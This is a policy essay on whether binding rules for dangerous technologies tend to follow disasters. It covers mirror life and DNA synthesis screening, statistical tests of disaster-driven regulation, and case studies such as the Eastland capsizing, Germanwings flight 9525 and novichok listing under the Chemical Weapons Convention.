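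A ban on mirror life would sacrifice little, because nobody has built it and researchers could still make mirror molecules for medicines. Yet most of the response has been advisory. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference declared that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

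The United States has gone furthest. In July 2026 the White House published a policy that stops federal funding for seven categories of dangerous research on pathogens. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms (Wain-Hobson 2026, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). Institutions that break the policy can lose federal funding for life sciences for up to five years. But the policy does not cover companies that pay for their own experiments. The law firm Jones Day (2026) quotes a passage from the policy saying that "additional statutory action is required" to stop such work nationwide. In September the Chinese news site Huxiu carried a report that no government had yet banned mirror-life research by law.

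The governance lag for mirror life has not started, because nobody has demonstrated the capability. A law passed now would come before the technology, but the case already shows that restraint requiring little sacrifice is not enough to produce a law. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, observes that prevention is proving harder than one might expect, even though almost all experts agree. One plausible reason is that legislators have little to gain from banning something that does not exist and that few voters have heard of.

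### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthetic DNA is a harder case because companies already sell it. Laboratories order custom DNA from suppliers, and some print their own on benchtop machines. A supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks the customer before deciding whether to fill the order. Many large suppliers screen voluntarily, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains, but a customer refused by one supplier can try another.

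In 2002 American researchers announced that they had built infectious poliovirus from DNA fragments bought by mail order. If that was the first demonstration of the danger, the governance lag in the United States has already lasted twenty-four years. A screening law would still be a foresight rule, because no attack with a synthesised pathogen has caused mass harm.

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a new DNA screening policy, fifteen months after the deadline in the president's order. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. Except for limited offline use, benchtop machines must refuse any job that an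 approved screening system has not authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and penalties include up to five years without federal funding. It does not cover private laboratories that take no federal money, and a later administration can revise it.

American officials used the same approach for recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued safety rules that bound only the researchers it funded. Over the next two years Congress considered extending the rules to private companies, but it passed no law as experiments continued without accidents and the alarm faded.

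Bipartisan screening bills are now before both chambers of Congress, and NTI wants legislators to combine them into a law that covers every supplier. Supporters of such a law have allies that the campaigners of the 1970s lacked. Major American DNA suppliers want a law for the whole market because firms that screen orders now compete with firms that don't. The heads of leading AI companies called for mandatory screening in an open letter in June. Even so, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles, and any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

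In December 2025, the European Commission proposed screening rules as part of the Biotech Act, a much larger bill meant mainly to make European biotechnology more competitive. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* describes duties to screen and report orders for certain high-risk products, along with rules for benchtop machines. The Commission justifies common rules by noting that national screening rules are "divergent or absent". Attaching the duties to a popular economic bill may help them pass, much as controls on mailing pathogens passed as part of the American terrorism law of 1996. But disputes over unrelated parts of the bill could delay them.

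The Act is not yet law. Its screening duties are in a proposed regulation that the European Parliament and the member governments both have to approve. Members of Austria's upper house were still debating it as a proposal on October 7, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). The position that EU governments reportedly agreed in June 2026 concerns a companion directive on genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs, according to ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* (2026).

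Even if both laws pass, customers could order from suppliers elsewhere. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34 percent. Hopkins suggests that the United States could extend its standards abroad by making screening a condition of selling to American customers. That would give foreign suppliers a commercial reason to screen without a treaty, but it would not affect suppliers with no American customers.

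## How often binding rules followed disasters

Governments wrote the Antarctic Treaty and the ban on blinding lasers without waiting for a disaster, but a few examples do not show how common such rules are. The more familiar lists of rules that did follow disasters have the same weakness. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen 2014) gives a typical list, pairing mining accidents with workplace safety laws, cholera with public health systems, thalidomide with the approval of drugs before sale, and London's "killer fogs" with pollution controls. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin 2007) observed that scholars of regulation now commonly assert that new statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals.

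Pairing a disaster with the law that followed can leave out earlier progress toward that law. More than 100 people died in 1937 after taking an unsafe medicine, and the American drug law of 1938 followed. But Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, notes that legislators had already settled most of their arguments over a new law when the bill stalled, and in her account the deaths hastened its passage.

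### Two different percentages

The question "how often do rules follow disasters?" can refer to the share of rules that came after a shock or to the share of shocks that led to a rule:

P(earlier shock | rule) = rules that followed a shock ÷ all rules

P(later rule | shock) = shocks that led to a rule ÷ all shocks

Suppose a century has 100 disasters and 10 binding rules, and nine of the rules each follow a different disaster. Then 90 percent of the rules followed a disaster, but only 9 percent of the disasters were followed by a rule. Historians would conclude either that disasters drive regulation or that governments usually ignore them, depending on whether they studied the rules or the disasters.

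The share of rules that followed a shock matters for the claim that shocks are necessary for rules, and the share of shocks followed by rules matters for the claim that they are sufficient. Testing whether shocks speed up rules also requires knowing how often governments adopt rules when there has been no recent shock. If that rate is as high as the rate after a shock, the shocks made no difference, even if 90 percent of rules came after one.

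A list of famous treaties can help estimate what share of binding rules followed a shock, but not what share of shocks led to binding rules, because it leaves out the shocks that led to none. It may also overstate the share of rules that followed a shock, since people are more likely to remember a rule with a dramatic story behind it. The Seabed Treaty, for example, has no such story, and few popular histories mention it.

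Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Recalibrating risk* that they chose oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes after which regulation typically changed, because they wanted to study how it changed rather than whether it would. As counterexamples, they note that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant regulatory change, and that the American acid rain programme of 1990 came without a crisis.

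### Natural disasters and policy

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), the broadest statistical test, examined whether countries hit unusually hard by natural hazards later improved their policies for reducing disaster risk. Under the UN's 2005 Hyogo Framework for Action, governments had scored their own progress on 22 activities from 1 to 5. The study measured the change in each of 85 countries by subtracting its average score for 2007–2011 from its average for 2011–2015.

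They compared this change with the number of disasters in 2007–2011 and with the resulting deaths, economic losses and people affected. They divided each figure by the country's long-term average, so a flood counted as severe if it was severe for that country. Their data included 10,976 events since 1970, but most happened before 2007 and were used only to calculate the averages.

The study found no association between disasters and better policy. About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with unusually bad disasters did no better than the others, and if anything slightly worse. Chile and Japan both had economic losses far above their long-term averages. Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest increase in the data, while Japan's did not change, despite the 2011 earthquake and tsunami.

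The result is limited because governments graded themselves and the scores covered planning and preparedness rather than binding law. The timing could also hide a real effect. If a flood in 2008 led to reforms by 2010, those reforms would raise the first period's score and reduce the measured improvement. Disasters may also have changed policies that the scores do not capture. In Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), Nohrstedt gives the example of Japan, which changed its energy policy after Fukushima.

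The study is still evidence against the general claim that worse disasters bring more reform. It is less relevant to dangerous technologies, because governments can ban weapons and experiments but can't ban earthquakes. It is almost irrelevant to treaties, because a country can improve its own flood warnings without the consent from rivals that a treaty may require.

Later studies have not found a clear effect either. *Assessing the myth of disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mondino and colleagues, 2024) looked at death rates instead of self-assessments. In 23 flood-prone countries, death rates rarely fell after the deadliest floods, after adjusting for the size and type of later floods. This is only an indirect test of whether rules followed, because a government can pass a law that fails to save lives.

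Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2025), in *The Impact of Climate Disasters on Climate Action*, counted laws on cutting emissions. Severe storms hit Western Europe in 1990, and four countries (Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands) had far more climate-related disasters than usual that year. Over the next decade, each passed about 0.3 fewer of these laws, on average, than the trend in twelve comparison countries would suggest. However, the average across both groups was only about 0.3 laws, so the estimate depends on a handful of statutes. The comparison group also includes Britain, where one of the same storms killed dozens of people. In addition, few voters in 1990 are likely to have seen a storm as a reason to cut emissions.

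### Votes after industrial disasters

*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (Kahn, 2007) compared 15 votes in the US House of Representatives soon after Love Canal, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* with a record of 380 environmental votes between 1973 and 2002. The average representative was less likely to take the pro-environment side, as identified by the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, on the 15 votes than on other votes in the same year.

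Kahn explains in UCLA's *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* that environmentalists proposed more ambitious measures after a disaster, and that moderates who had supported milder ones voted against them. The drop in pro-green votes therefore does not mean that representatives had turned against regulation. Kahn stresses that the disasters did not lead to less regulation.

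Most of the 15 votes were on amendments, which tend to be more divisive than whole bills, although UCLA describes them as votes on bills. In November 1989 the House voted on six amendments on oil spill liability and the powers of the states, and Kahn's sample includes the four that the League listed as key votes. The House then passed the whole bill by 375 votes to 5, but the sample leaves out that vote because the League had not listed it. The environmental side won eight of the 15 votes. One of these, a year after Bhopal, required companies to report their toxic emissions and passed by 212 to 211. A disaster can therefore lead to a binding rule even when representatives support the proposal less than they support other environmental measures.

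In *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, Chen and Kappelman (2025) estimated the positions on gun policy of 1,864 legislators in six American states from 2011 to 2022, and tested whether these changed after a mass shooting in or near a legislator's district. Across 28 shootings, they found no average change. In California the estimate was −0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.15 to 0.11, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. They also interviewed five Californian legislators whose districts had experienced a shooting. Most described themselves as responsive, but the voting records did not show it.

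Because this method compares legislators within a state, it would miss the effect of a shooting that changed every legislator's position equally. This seriously limits how well the result applies to treaties, since the shocks credited with treaties were usually known everywhere. Chen and Kappelman also cite research by Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, who found that state legislatures introduced about 15 percent more firearm bills in the year after a mass shooting. Together with Kahn's explanation, this suggests that shocks affect legislators' attention and proposals more reliably than their votes.

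None of these studies tests treaties. *Arms control agreements*, a thesis on treaties from 1816 to 1987, comes closer, but it examines gradual trends in military spending and hostility between states before and after each agreement, rather than shocks.

### A count of twenty rules

The table below applies one set of coding rules to sixteen treaties and four national measures. These cases are illustrative, not a random sample. The table mainly shows how much the first percentage depends on definitions.

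- **Window:** the shock came no more than ten years before the rule entered into force.
- **Loose reading:** the shock involved the same or a closely related hazard, and one can plausibly argue that it influenced the rule.
- **Strict reading:** the shock also exposed the specific danger that the rule addresses, and nothing else explains the rule at least as well.
- **Earlier text:** "yes" means that a full draft existed before the shock, and "partly" means a proposal, a guideline or a narrower rule.

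An asterisk marks a case that a reasonable person could code differently.

| Rule and year in force | Level | Shock, and time to entry into force | Earlier text | Followed a shock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Declaration, 1900 | International | None | – | No |
| Geneva Protocol, 1928* | International | Gas warfare to 1918, 9 years 3 months | Partly | Loose only |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1961* | International | None | – | No |
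| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963* | International | Castle Bravo, 9 years 7 months | No | Strict and loose |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967* | International | Starfish Prime, 5 years 3 months | Partly | Loose only |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco, 1969* | International | Missile crisis, 6 years 6 months | Partly | Strict and loose |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970* | International | Missile crisis, 7 years 4 months | Partly | Loose only |
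| Seabed Treaty, 1972* | International | Palomares, 6 years 4 months | No | Loose only |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975* | International | Dugway sheep deaths, 7 years | Partly | Loose only |
| Nuclear accident notification, 1986 | International | Chernobyl, 6 months | Partly | Strict and loose |
| Montreal Protocol, 1989* | International | Ozone hole, 3 years 7 months | Partly | Loose only |
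| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1996* | International | Chernobyl, 10 years 6 months | Partly | No, outside window |
| ILO convention on industrial accidents, 1997* | International | Bhopal, 12 years 1 month | No | No, outside window |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997* | International | Halabja, 9 years 1 month | Yes | Loose only |
| Blinding lasers protocol, 1998 | International | None | – | No |
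| Oviedo Convention, 1999 | International | None | – | No |
| US ban on CFCs in most spray cans, 1978 | National | None | – | No |
| US Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | National | *Exxon Valdez*, 1 year 5 months | Yes | Strict and loose |
| Japan's sarin law, 1995 | National | Tokyo subway attack, 6 weeks | No | Strict and loose |
| China's crime of implanting edited embryos, 2021 | National | Gene-edited births, 2 years 3 months | Partly | Strict and loose |

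Six of the 20 rules (30 percent) followed a shock on the strict reading, and 13 (65 percent) did on the loose reading. The gap is wider among the 16 treaties, of which three followed a shock on the strict reading and ten on the loose reading. Three of the four national measures followed a shock on both readings, but people study those three largely because of the disasters that preceded them.

The disputed cases could change both figures. The test ban meets the strict reading because Castle Bravo started the campaign against fallout, but a reader who credits years of accumulating fallout instead would exclude it. A reader who thinks Latin America would have banned nuclear weapons without the missile crisis would also exclude the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Excluding both would lower the strict share to 20 percent.

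The loose share would be higher if the table measured to adoption rather than entry into force. That would add the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which misses the ten-year limit by six months, and the ILO convention, which misses it by about two years. One could also argue that Castle Bravo influenced the Antarctic ban on nuclear explosions, which entered into force seven years and three months later. Counting all three would raise the loose share to 80 percent. The Geneva Protocol, however, counts only because the table measures from the end of the First World War. Measured from Ypres, even its signature came two months after the ten-year limit.

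Of the 13 rules that count under the loose definition, ten had at least a partial text before the shock. This is only weak evidence that ready solutions matter, because the table includes no shocks that failed to produce a rule. After Fukushima, for example, governments had a draft amendment but did not adopt it.

### How many matches are coincidence?

Even the loose figure of 65 percent may mean very little. Suppose shocks have no effect on lawmaking and arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that at least one falls in the T years before any given rule is:

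P(at least one shock) = 1 − e^(−λT)

If shocks arrive once in five years on average, λ is 0.2. Over a five-year window, λT is 1, so the chance is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 percent. In other words, 63 percent of rules would follow a shock within five years even if no shock had ever caused a rule. Longer windows and more frequent shocks make the problem worse:

| Average time between shocks | Two-year window | Five-year window | Ten-year window |
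|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 33% | 63% | 86% |
| 10 years | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 25 years | 8% | 18% | 33% |
| 50 years | 4% | 10% | 18% |

The count of twenty rules used a ten-year window. If each hazard produced one relevant event a decade on average, 63 percent of rules would follow an event within that window by coincidence alone, which is almost exactly the loose share. Nuclear weapons events were more frequent, with Castle Bravo, Starfish Prime, the missile crisis and the Palomares accident all between 1954 and 1966. At an average of one event every three years, 96 percent of rules would follow at least one within ten years. So it is unsurprising that all six of the table's treaties restricting nuclear weapons or tests entered into force within ten years of such an event, including the Antarctic Treaty, which the table lists as following no shock.

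These figures assume that shocks arrive independently and at a steady rate. If shocks cluster, the quiet periods between them are longer, and fewer rules will follow a shock by chance. The formula also does not account for what the rules contain. Coincidence is a poor explanation for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents that took effect six months after Chernobyl, or for a Japanese law that named sarin six weeks after the subway attack. If relevant events came once in ten years, the chance of one in the six months before a given rule would be about 5 percent.

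A shorter window would include fewer coincidences but miss more slow responses. Balleisen warns that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because people need time to establish causes and work out policies. For the shocks in the table, a five-year limit would cut the loose count from 13 rules to five, or to six if the missile crisis replaces Castle Bravo as the shock before the test ban. No window avoids both problems, so researchers also need evidence from the negotiations that the shock and the rule were connected.

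### What a proper dataset would need

A better test would start from a list that includes failed proposals as well as adopted rules. Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, has compiled a dataset of all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, with their dates of signature and any entry into force. Researchers could use it to study agreements that governments discussed but never concluded, which lists of famous treaties omit.

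Researchers would have to add a separate list of shocks, selected by a threshold set in advance, such as the number of deaths or the amount of press coverage in the first week. Near misses would need their own rule, because a death threshold would exclude the Cuban missile crisis.

Researchers could then record, for each hazard in each year, whether a shock had occurred in the previous five years and whether a binding rule entered into force. The comparison they need is:

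rate ratio = rules per year soon after a shock ÷ rules per year at other times

If a group of hazards had six rules in the 100 years of observation that came soon after a shock, and six in the other 300 years, the yearly rate would be 0.06 after shocks and 0.02 otherwise, a ratio of 3. If the timing were only coincidence, the ratio would be about 1. The calculation needs data on the years without a recent shock, which case histories almost never include.

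A ratio above 1 would not prove that shocks caused the rules. An arms race can produce both more accidents and more interest in treaties, so the dataset would also need measures of military spending and hostility between states. It should also record each government's position before the shock and whether a draft of the rules already existed. Researchers could then test whether shocks lead to rules more often when a draft is ready, which they cannot do with only a list of successes.

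Kreps's list covers only arms control, so it leaves out embryo editing, oil tankers and pesticide plants. Any one hazard also has few treaties, so the estimates would be imprecise even with perfect coding. National laws would provide many more observations, because researchers could compare how dozens of countries responded to the same foreign disaster. Chernobyl would be a good first case, since its fallout reached countries with very different nuclear laws and plans for changing them.

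## Rules shaped by the last disaster

Legislators who act soon after a disaster tend to forbid the particular way the harm happened, but similar harm can happen in other ways. We therefore can't judge from the number of rules that followed disasters whether those rules will prevent the next one. The lifeboat rules that followed the sinking of the *Titanic* and the cockpit doors that airlines strengthened after September 11 both had this weakness. The Chemical Weapons Convention largely avoided it, because its ban does not depend on a list of known weapons.

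### Why crisis-made rules are often narrow

After a disaster, people want to know what went wrong and who was to blame, and pointing to a specific fault answers both questions better than pointing to a general weakness. Legislators can respond to a shortage of lifeboats by requiring more of them, but it is harder to base a bill on the finding that nobody checks whether passenger ships are safe, because that problem has many possible remedies. Legislators who act quickly are also more likely to choose remedies that officials can see and count.

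A vivid danger can also distract officials from a more likely one. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, argues that after September 11, federal funding led American states and cities to focus more on terrorism than on natural disasters, which were more likely. Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into the new Department of Homeland Security, although the emergency response to the attacks had worked reasonably well. Birkland partly blames these choices for the poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. But FEMA's decline had begun before the attacks, and he accepts that Katrina might have overwhelmed even the stronger agency of the 1990s.

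Drafters in a hurry also use proposals they already have. This can produce a broad law that has little to do with the disaster. In Birkland's *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, official responses fall into five patterns:

- Officials change policy abruptly without studying the event. His example is the Patriot Act.
- Officials publish an incomplete investigation that states the obvious or protects them from blame, such as the White House report on Katrina.
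- Officials investigate and change policy, but the changes have little to do with the findings. The government created the Department of Homeland Security two days before it set up the September 11 commission.
- Investigators do careful work, but cost, delay or opposition prevents any change.
- Investigators do careful work, and officials act on it.

Only the last pattern is real learning. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, Birkland (2009) calls the reports that come out of the first three "fantasy learning documents" and says their purpose is to prove that someone in authority has "done something". He considers the first three patterns common but does not count how often they occur.

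His example of real learning is the investigation into the 2003 breakup of the space shuttle *Columbia*. It led NASA to inspect heat shields more closely and protect the wings from falling foam. Even this case shows how hard it is to look beyond a specific fault. After the shuttle *Challenger* accident in 1986, NASA redesigned the booster joint that had failed, but the *Columbia* investigators found that similar management weaknesses lay behind both accidents.

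### The *Titanic*'s lifeboats and the *Eastland*

The *Titanic* sank in April 1912 with lifeboat places for only about half the people aboard, and some 1,500 died. Regulators had based lifeboat requirements on a ship's tonnage rather than the number of people it carried. According to *Remembering the Eastland* (Christensen 2015), American officials switched to passenger capacity that same month. The Seamen's Act, which became law in March 1915, required passenger ships to carry more boats and rafts from November.

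The *Eastland*, an excursion steamer on the Great Lakes, was already unstable. Its builders calculated the stability of the original design, then apparently shortened the ship by 60 feet and added a passenger deck. Nobody tested the altered ship, and the law did not require a test. In 1904 the ship leaned so far to both sides that it nearly capsized. The crew kept it upright with water in ballast tanks that had no gauges. Smithsonian Magazine recounts that the historian George Hilton compared the ship to a bicycle because it was unstable while loading but stable under way, and that safety inspectors looked only at how it performed under way.

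In early July 1915 the owners added three lifeboats and six rafts, which weighed an estimated 10 to 14 tons, to the top deck. The Seamen's Act was not yet in force, but they feared it would reduce the number of passengers they could carry. With the extra boats aboard, an inspector approved a new limit of 2,500 passengers and 70 crew. On July 24 the ship took on a full load for a company picnic and rolled over at its dock in the Chicago River, killing 844 people.

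Writers disagree about how much the lifeboats contributed to the *Eastland*'s capsizing. gCaptain's *Titanic Movie* claims that the ship very likely would not have capsized if the *Titanic* had not sunk. It attributes the lifeboats to the 1914 international convention on safety at sea, but that treaty never entered into force. The relevant law was the Seamen's Act. A review quoted on the publisher's page for Hilton (1995), *Eastland*, blames both the lifeboats and other alterations. Christensen argues that the ship's design and repeated modifications made the disaster inevitable.

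The other alterations make it hard to isolate the effect of the boats. That spring the owners had also laid between 30 and nearly 60 tons of concrete to strengthen rotting decks. The concrete was heavier than the boats but lower in the ship, and height matters as much as weight:

rise in the ship's centre of gravity ≈ added weight × its height above that centre ÷ total weight of the ship

The concrete was not necessarily the larger cause, because the effect of added weight also depends on its height. With invented heights as an example, 12 tons of boats 20 feet above the centre of gravity would raise it about as much as 48 tons of concrete 5 feet above.

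The boats also allowed the owners to carry more passengers. The limit had been 2,000 in the 1913 season. If it was still about that in June 1915, the new certificate allowed 500 more people. At 140 pounds each, the extra passengers would have weighed 35 tons, more than twice as much as the boats and rafts.

The *Titanic* rules therefore probably contributed to the disaster, but the ship was already dangerous without them, having nearly capsized eleven years earlier. The main flaw was that officials set passenger limits partly by lifeboat space without requiring proof that the ship could safely carry the people or the boats. A.A. Schantz, a shipping executive, had warned a Senate committee in December 1913 that the extra boats would make ships top-heavy and would probably cause one to capsize on the Great Lakes. Senators had some reason to discount his warning, since his company would have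 had to pay for the boats.

Officials had also considered stability. The 1912 order included a reminder that inspectors would be personally responsible for accidents caused by overloading. But the inspection service had no power to demand stability tests, and a district supervisor told the *Eastland* inquiry that his staff could not have done the calculations.

After the capsizing, the visible remedy again came first. Within two weeks Chicago required large passenger steamers to pass stability tests. In the first test, workers moved 7,500 sandbags, each weighing 100 pounds, to one side of the *Christopher Columbus*, which leaned 12 degrees and passed. In 1917 Congress gave senior inspectors more control over passenger limits. Within two weeks of the disaster, investigators had also recommended a board of naval architects to approve ship designs, but that took years longer.

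### The cockpit door on Germanwings flight 9525

After September 11, airlines reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, says an American team of aircraft designers, airlines and crew representatives judged the safety risks of stronger doors small compared with the danger of an intruder. New international rules required doors that could withstand gunfire and grenade fragments and that pilots could lock from their seats. Crew members outside could enter an emergency code if the pilots were incapacitated, but a pilot inside could block it.

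On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit while the plane was cruising. The co-pilot, who had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, set the autopilot to descend and kept the door locked. The cockpit recorder picked up knocking, a muffled voice asking him to open the door, and then violent blows. The plane hit a mountainside in the French Alps less than eleven minutes after the captain had left, killing all 150 people aboard.

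The danger of a pilot deliberately crashing a plane was already known in 2001. BEA lists four passenger flights between 1982 and 1999 that a pilot deliberately crashed, or may have. The four crashes killed 389 people. In November 2013, a captain alone in the cockpit of a Mozambican airliner set the plane to descend into the ground in Namibia while someone knocked on the door, and 33 people died. Despite that warning, European rules still allowed a pilot to be alone in the cockpit when the Germanwings crash happened sixteen months later.

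BEA concluded that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides", but it did not recommend a new door. It considered fingerprint locks, keys that a pilot could take out of the cockpit, and a layout with the lavatory behind the secure door, but these either weakened protection against intruders or added cost for little or no security benefit. BEA still thought hijacking was the greater threat. A locked door can also protect passengers from a pilot. In 2012 a JetBlue captain who was behaving erratically left the cockpit and later tried to enter his code to return. His co-pilot told passengers to restrain him and landed the plane with the help of an off-duty captain.

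Strengthening the doors was therefore reasonable, but it was a mistake to overlook how the new doors would change an existing danger. The BEA made eleven recommendations, covering the medical assessment of pilots, support for those who lose their licences, and when doctors may break confidentiality. These measures address the danger more directly than a different lock would, but they are less visible to passengers.

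Europe's first response was another specific fix. Three days after the crash, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, advised airlines to keep at least two crew members in the cockpit at all times. A second person could open the door and might deter a suicidal pilot. But in two earlier crashes on BEA's list, in Japan in 1982 and Morocco in 1994, a second pilot was in the cockpit and could not prevent the crash.

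### The poison that was not on the list

On March 4, 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. Both victims survived, but the same chemical killed someone else that summer. The British government blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

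The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that set out what governments declare and what inspectors check. The nerve agent used in the Salisbury attack was not on any of them. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, notes that the schedules had not changed since the treaty entered into force in 1997, despite published claims about Soviet research on Novichok agents. Governments put the question of adding these agents on the agenda only after the attack.

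However, the attack was already illegal. The convention defines any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Under this rule, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, a new nerve agent is illegal as a weapon from the start. That rules out arguments like the one Germany made in 1915, that the 1899 ban covered only "projectiles".

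One reason for the difference is that negotiators did not write the convention in the months after an attack. Experts had worked on definitions based on purpose since the 1930s, and governments had seen armies use many different gases. But a rule written quickly can also cover more than one weapon. Japan's 1995 law, passed thirty days after the Tokyo subway attack, covered sarin "and similar substances".

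In November 2019 the convention's members adopted two sets of additions by consensus, according to the *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) from OPCW, the convention's inspection body. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed one set, and Russia proposed the other. The additions placed novichoks and some chemicals called carbamates under the treaty's strictest reporting and inspection rules. Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* describes this as the first modification to the treaty. The changes took effect on June 7, 2020 (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019), two years and three months after the attack.

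The two proposals also show how hard it is to decide what a list should cover. The three Western countries defined two broad families of chemicals by their structure. By Kelle's conservative count, these families cover about 300 billion possible molecules. Russia objected that some of these molecules might not be very toxic, and that two families might still be too few. Its own versions of the same families covered only seven molecules.

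On August 20, 2020, less than eleven weeks after the changes took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from another novichok. The agent combined structural features of two newly listed groups but belonged to neither. Kelle concludes that no list, "no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete".

### Controlling by list, purpose or function

A list controls named items. A purpose test controls an item based on what someone intends to do with it. A function test controls anything that can do a specified kind of harm, such as any chemical above a set toxicity level.

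| Control by | What officials must establish | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | The item is on the list | People know in advance what the law covers | Misses new items |
| Purpose | Someone intends to use the item for harm | Covers new items automatically | Intent is hard to prove before an attack |
| Function | The item can do the specified harm | Covers new items without proof of intent | Tests can be slow, costly or dangerous |

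Lists make enforcement easier. A company can check whether it needs a licence, and a prosecutor can prove illegal possession without knowing what the owner planned. The American select agent rules used a list because proof of purpose had been a weak safeguard against people buying dangerous pathogens. But would-be attackers can also use a list to see which substances will attract less scrutiny.

Lists can also be hard to use. When a list includes families of molecules, as the convention's schedules do, someone has to work out whether a particular chemical belongs to one. Kelle points out that this may be straightforward for a chemist but impractical for many officials who have to apply the rules. Software could help, but governments would first have to agree on how to test and approve it.

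A purpose test removes the need to name every chemical, but it leaves more room for dispute. Many industrial chemicals are toxic, so officials need evidence of what the owner planned, and the owner can offer an innocent explanation. Quantities help, because an innocent explanation is less plausible when a factory holds far more of a chemical than its products require. The convention therefore bases its ban on purpose but relies mainly on lists for routine declarations and inspections.

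Broad legal coverage also does not ensure enforcement. After the Navalny poisoning, Britain and 44 other countries formally asked Russia for clarification. Kelle says Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not answer their questions. As of his 2022 paper, no government had requested a challenge inspection, the convention's strongest tool for checking a suspected breach. A longer list would not have solved this, because governments were reluctant to escalate a dispute with a powerful state.

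Lists are likely to work even less well in biology if designing new variants becomes easy. A list names known organisms, toxins or genetic sequences, but a small change can produce something unlisted that may still work. A protein of 100 amino acids, for example, has 4,950 × 19², or about 1.8 million, variants that differ from it at exactly two positions. Many would be harmless or useless, but nobody could test and list them all. Regulators can cover sequences that resemble a listed one, as the chemical schedules cover families of molecules, but a design with a new sequence and the same effect could still fall outside the rules.

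The alternatives to lists are also harder to apply in biology. Quantity is weaker evidence of purpose, because a small sample of a living organism can multiply. A function test would have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does, and making the organism to find out could be the experiment regulators want to prevent. Lists will probably remain useful for catching known dangers, but regulators would need to combine them with checks on customers and on what a sequence is likely to do.

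### The case for narrow rules

Narrow rules have advantages. Legislators find them easier to pass, as Kahn's account of moderates rejecting ambitious environmental measures suggests. Inspectors can check them, and companies know what to do. They also limit the damage if regulators have misunderstood the technology. In 1912, a broad rule on ship safety might have taken years to negotiate, while passengers sailed without enough lifeboats.

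Governments can also widen a narrow rule later. When the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed on the text of changes to its lists of chemicals, the changes took effect a little over six months later because they did not require ratification. Negotiators who can agree only on a short list should therefore try to include a simple procedure for adding to it.

Governments often wait for another shock before they widen a rule written after a disaster. American officials gained authority over passenger ships' stability only after the *Eastland* capsized, and states added novichoks to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules only after the Salisbury poisonings. A narrow rule can also delay a broader one if the public assumes that legislators have solved the problem.

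### Review and sunset clauses

Scheduled reviews are meant to correct a hasty rule before the next disaster. A review clause requires officials to re-examine a rule by a certain date, but the rule stays in force unless someone changes it. A sunset clause ends the rule on a certain date unless legislators renew it.

A review can loosen a precaution that officials later decide they need, as happened with Europe's non-binding advice to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. EASA issued the advice as a temporary measure, and an expert task force then asked for an evaluation after a year. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) reported on how well the advice was working. That July, the Flight Safety Foundation reports, the agency changed the advice to let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments. EASA has since gone back to recommending two people at all times.

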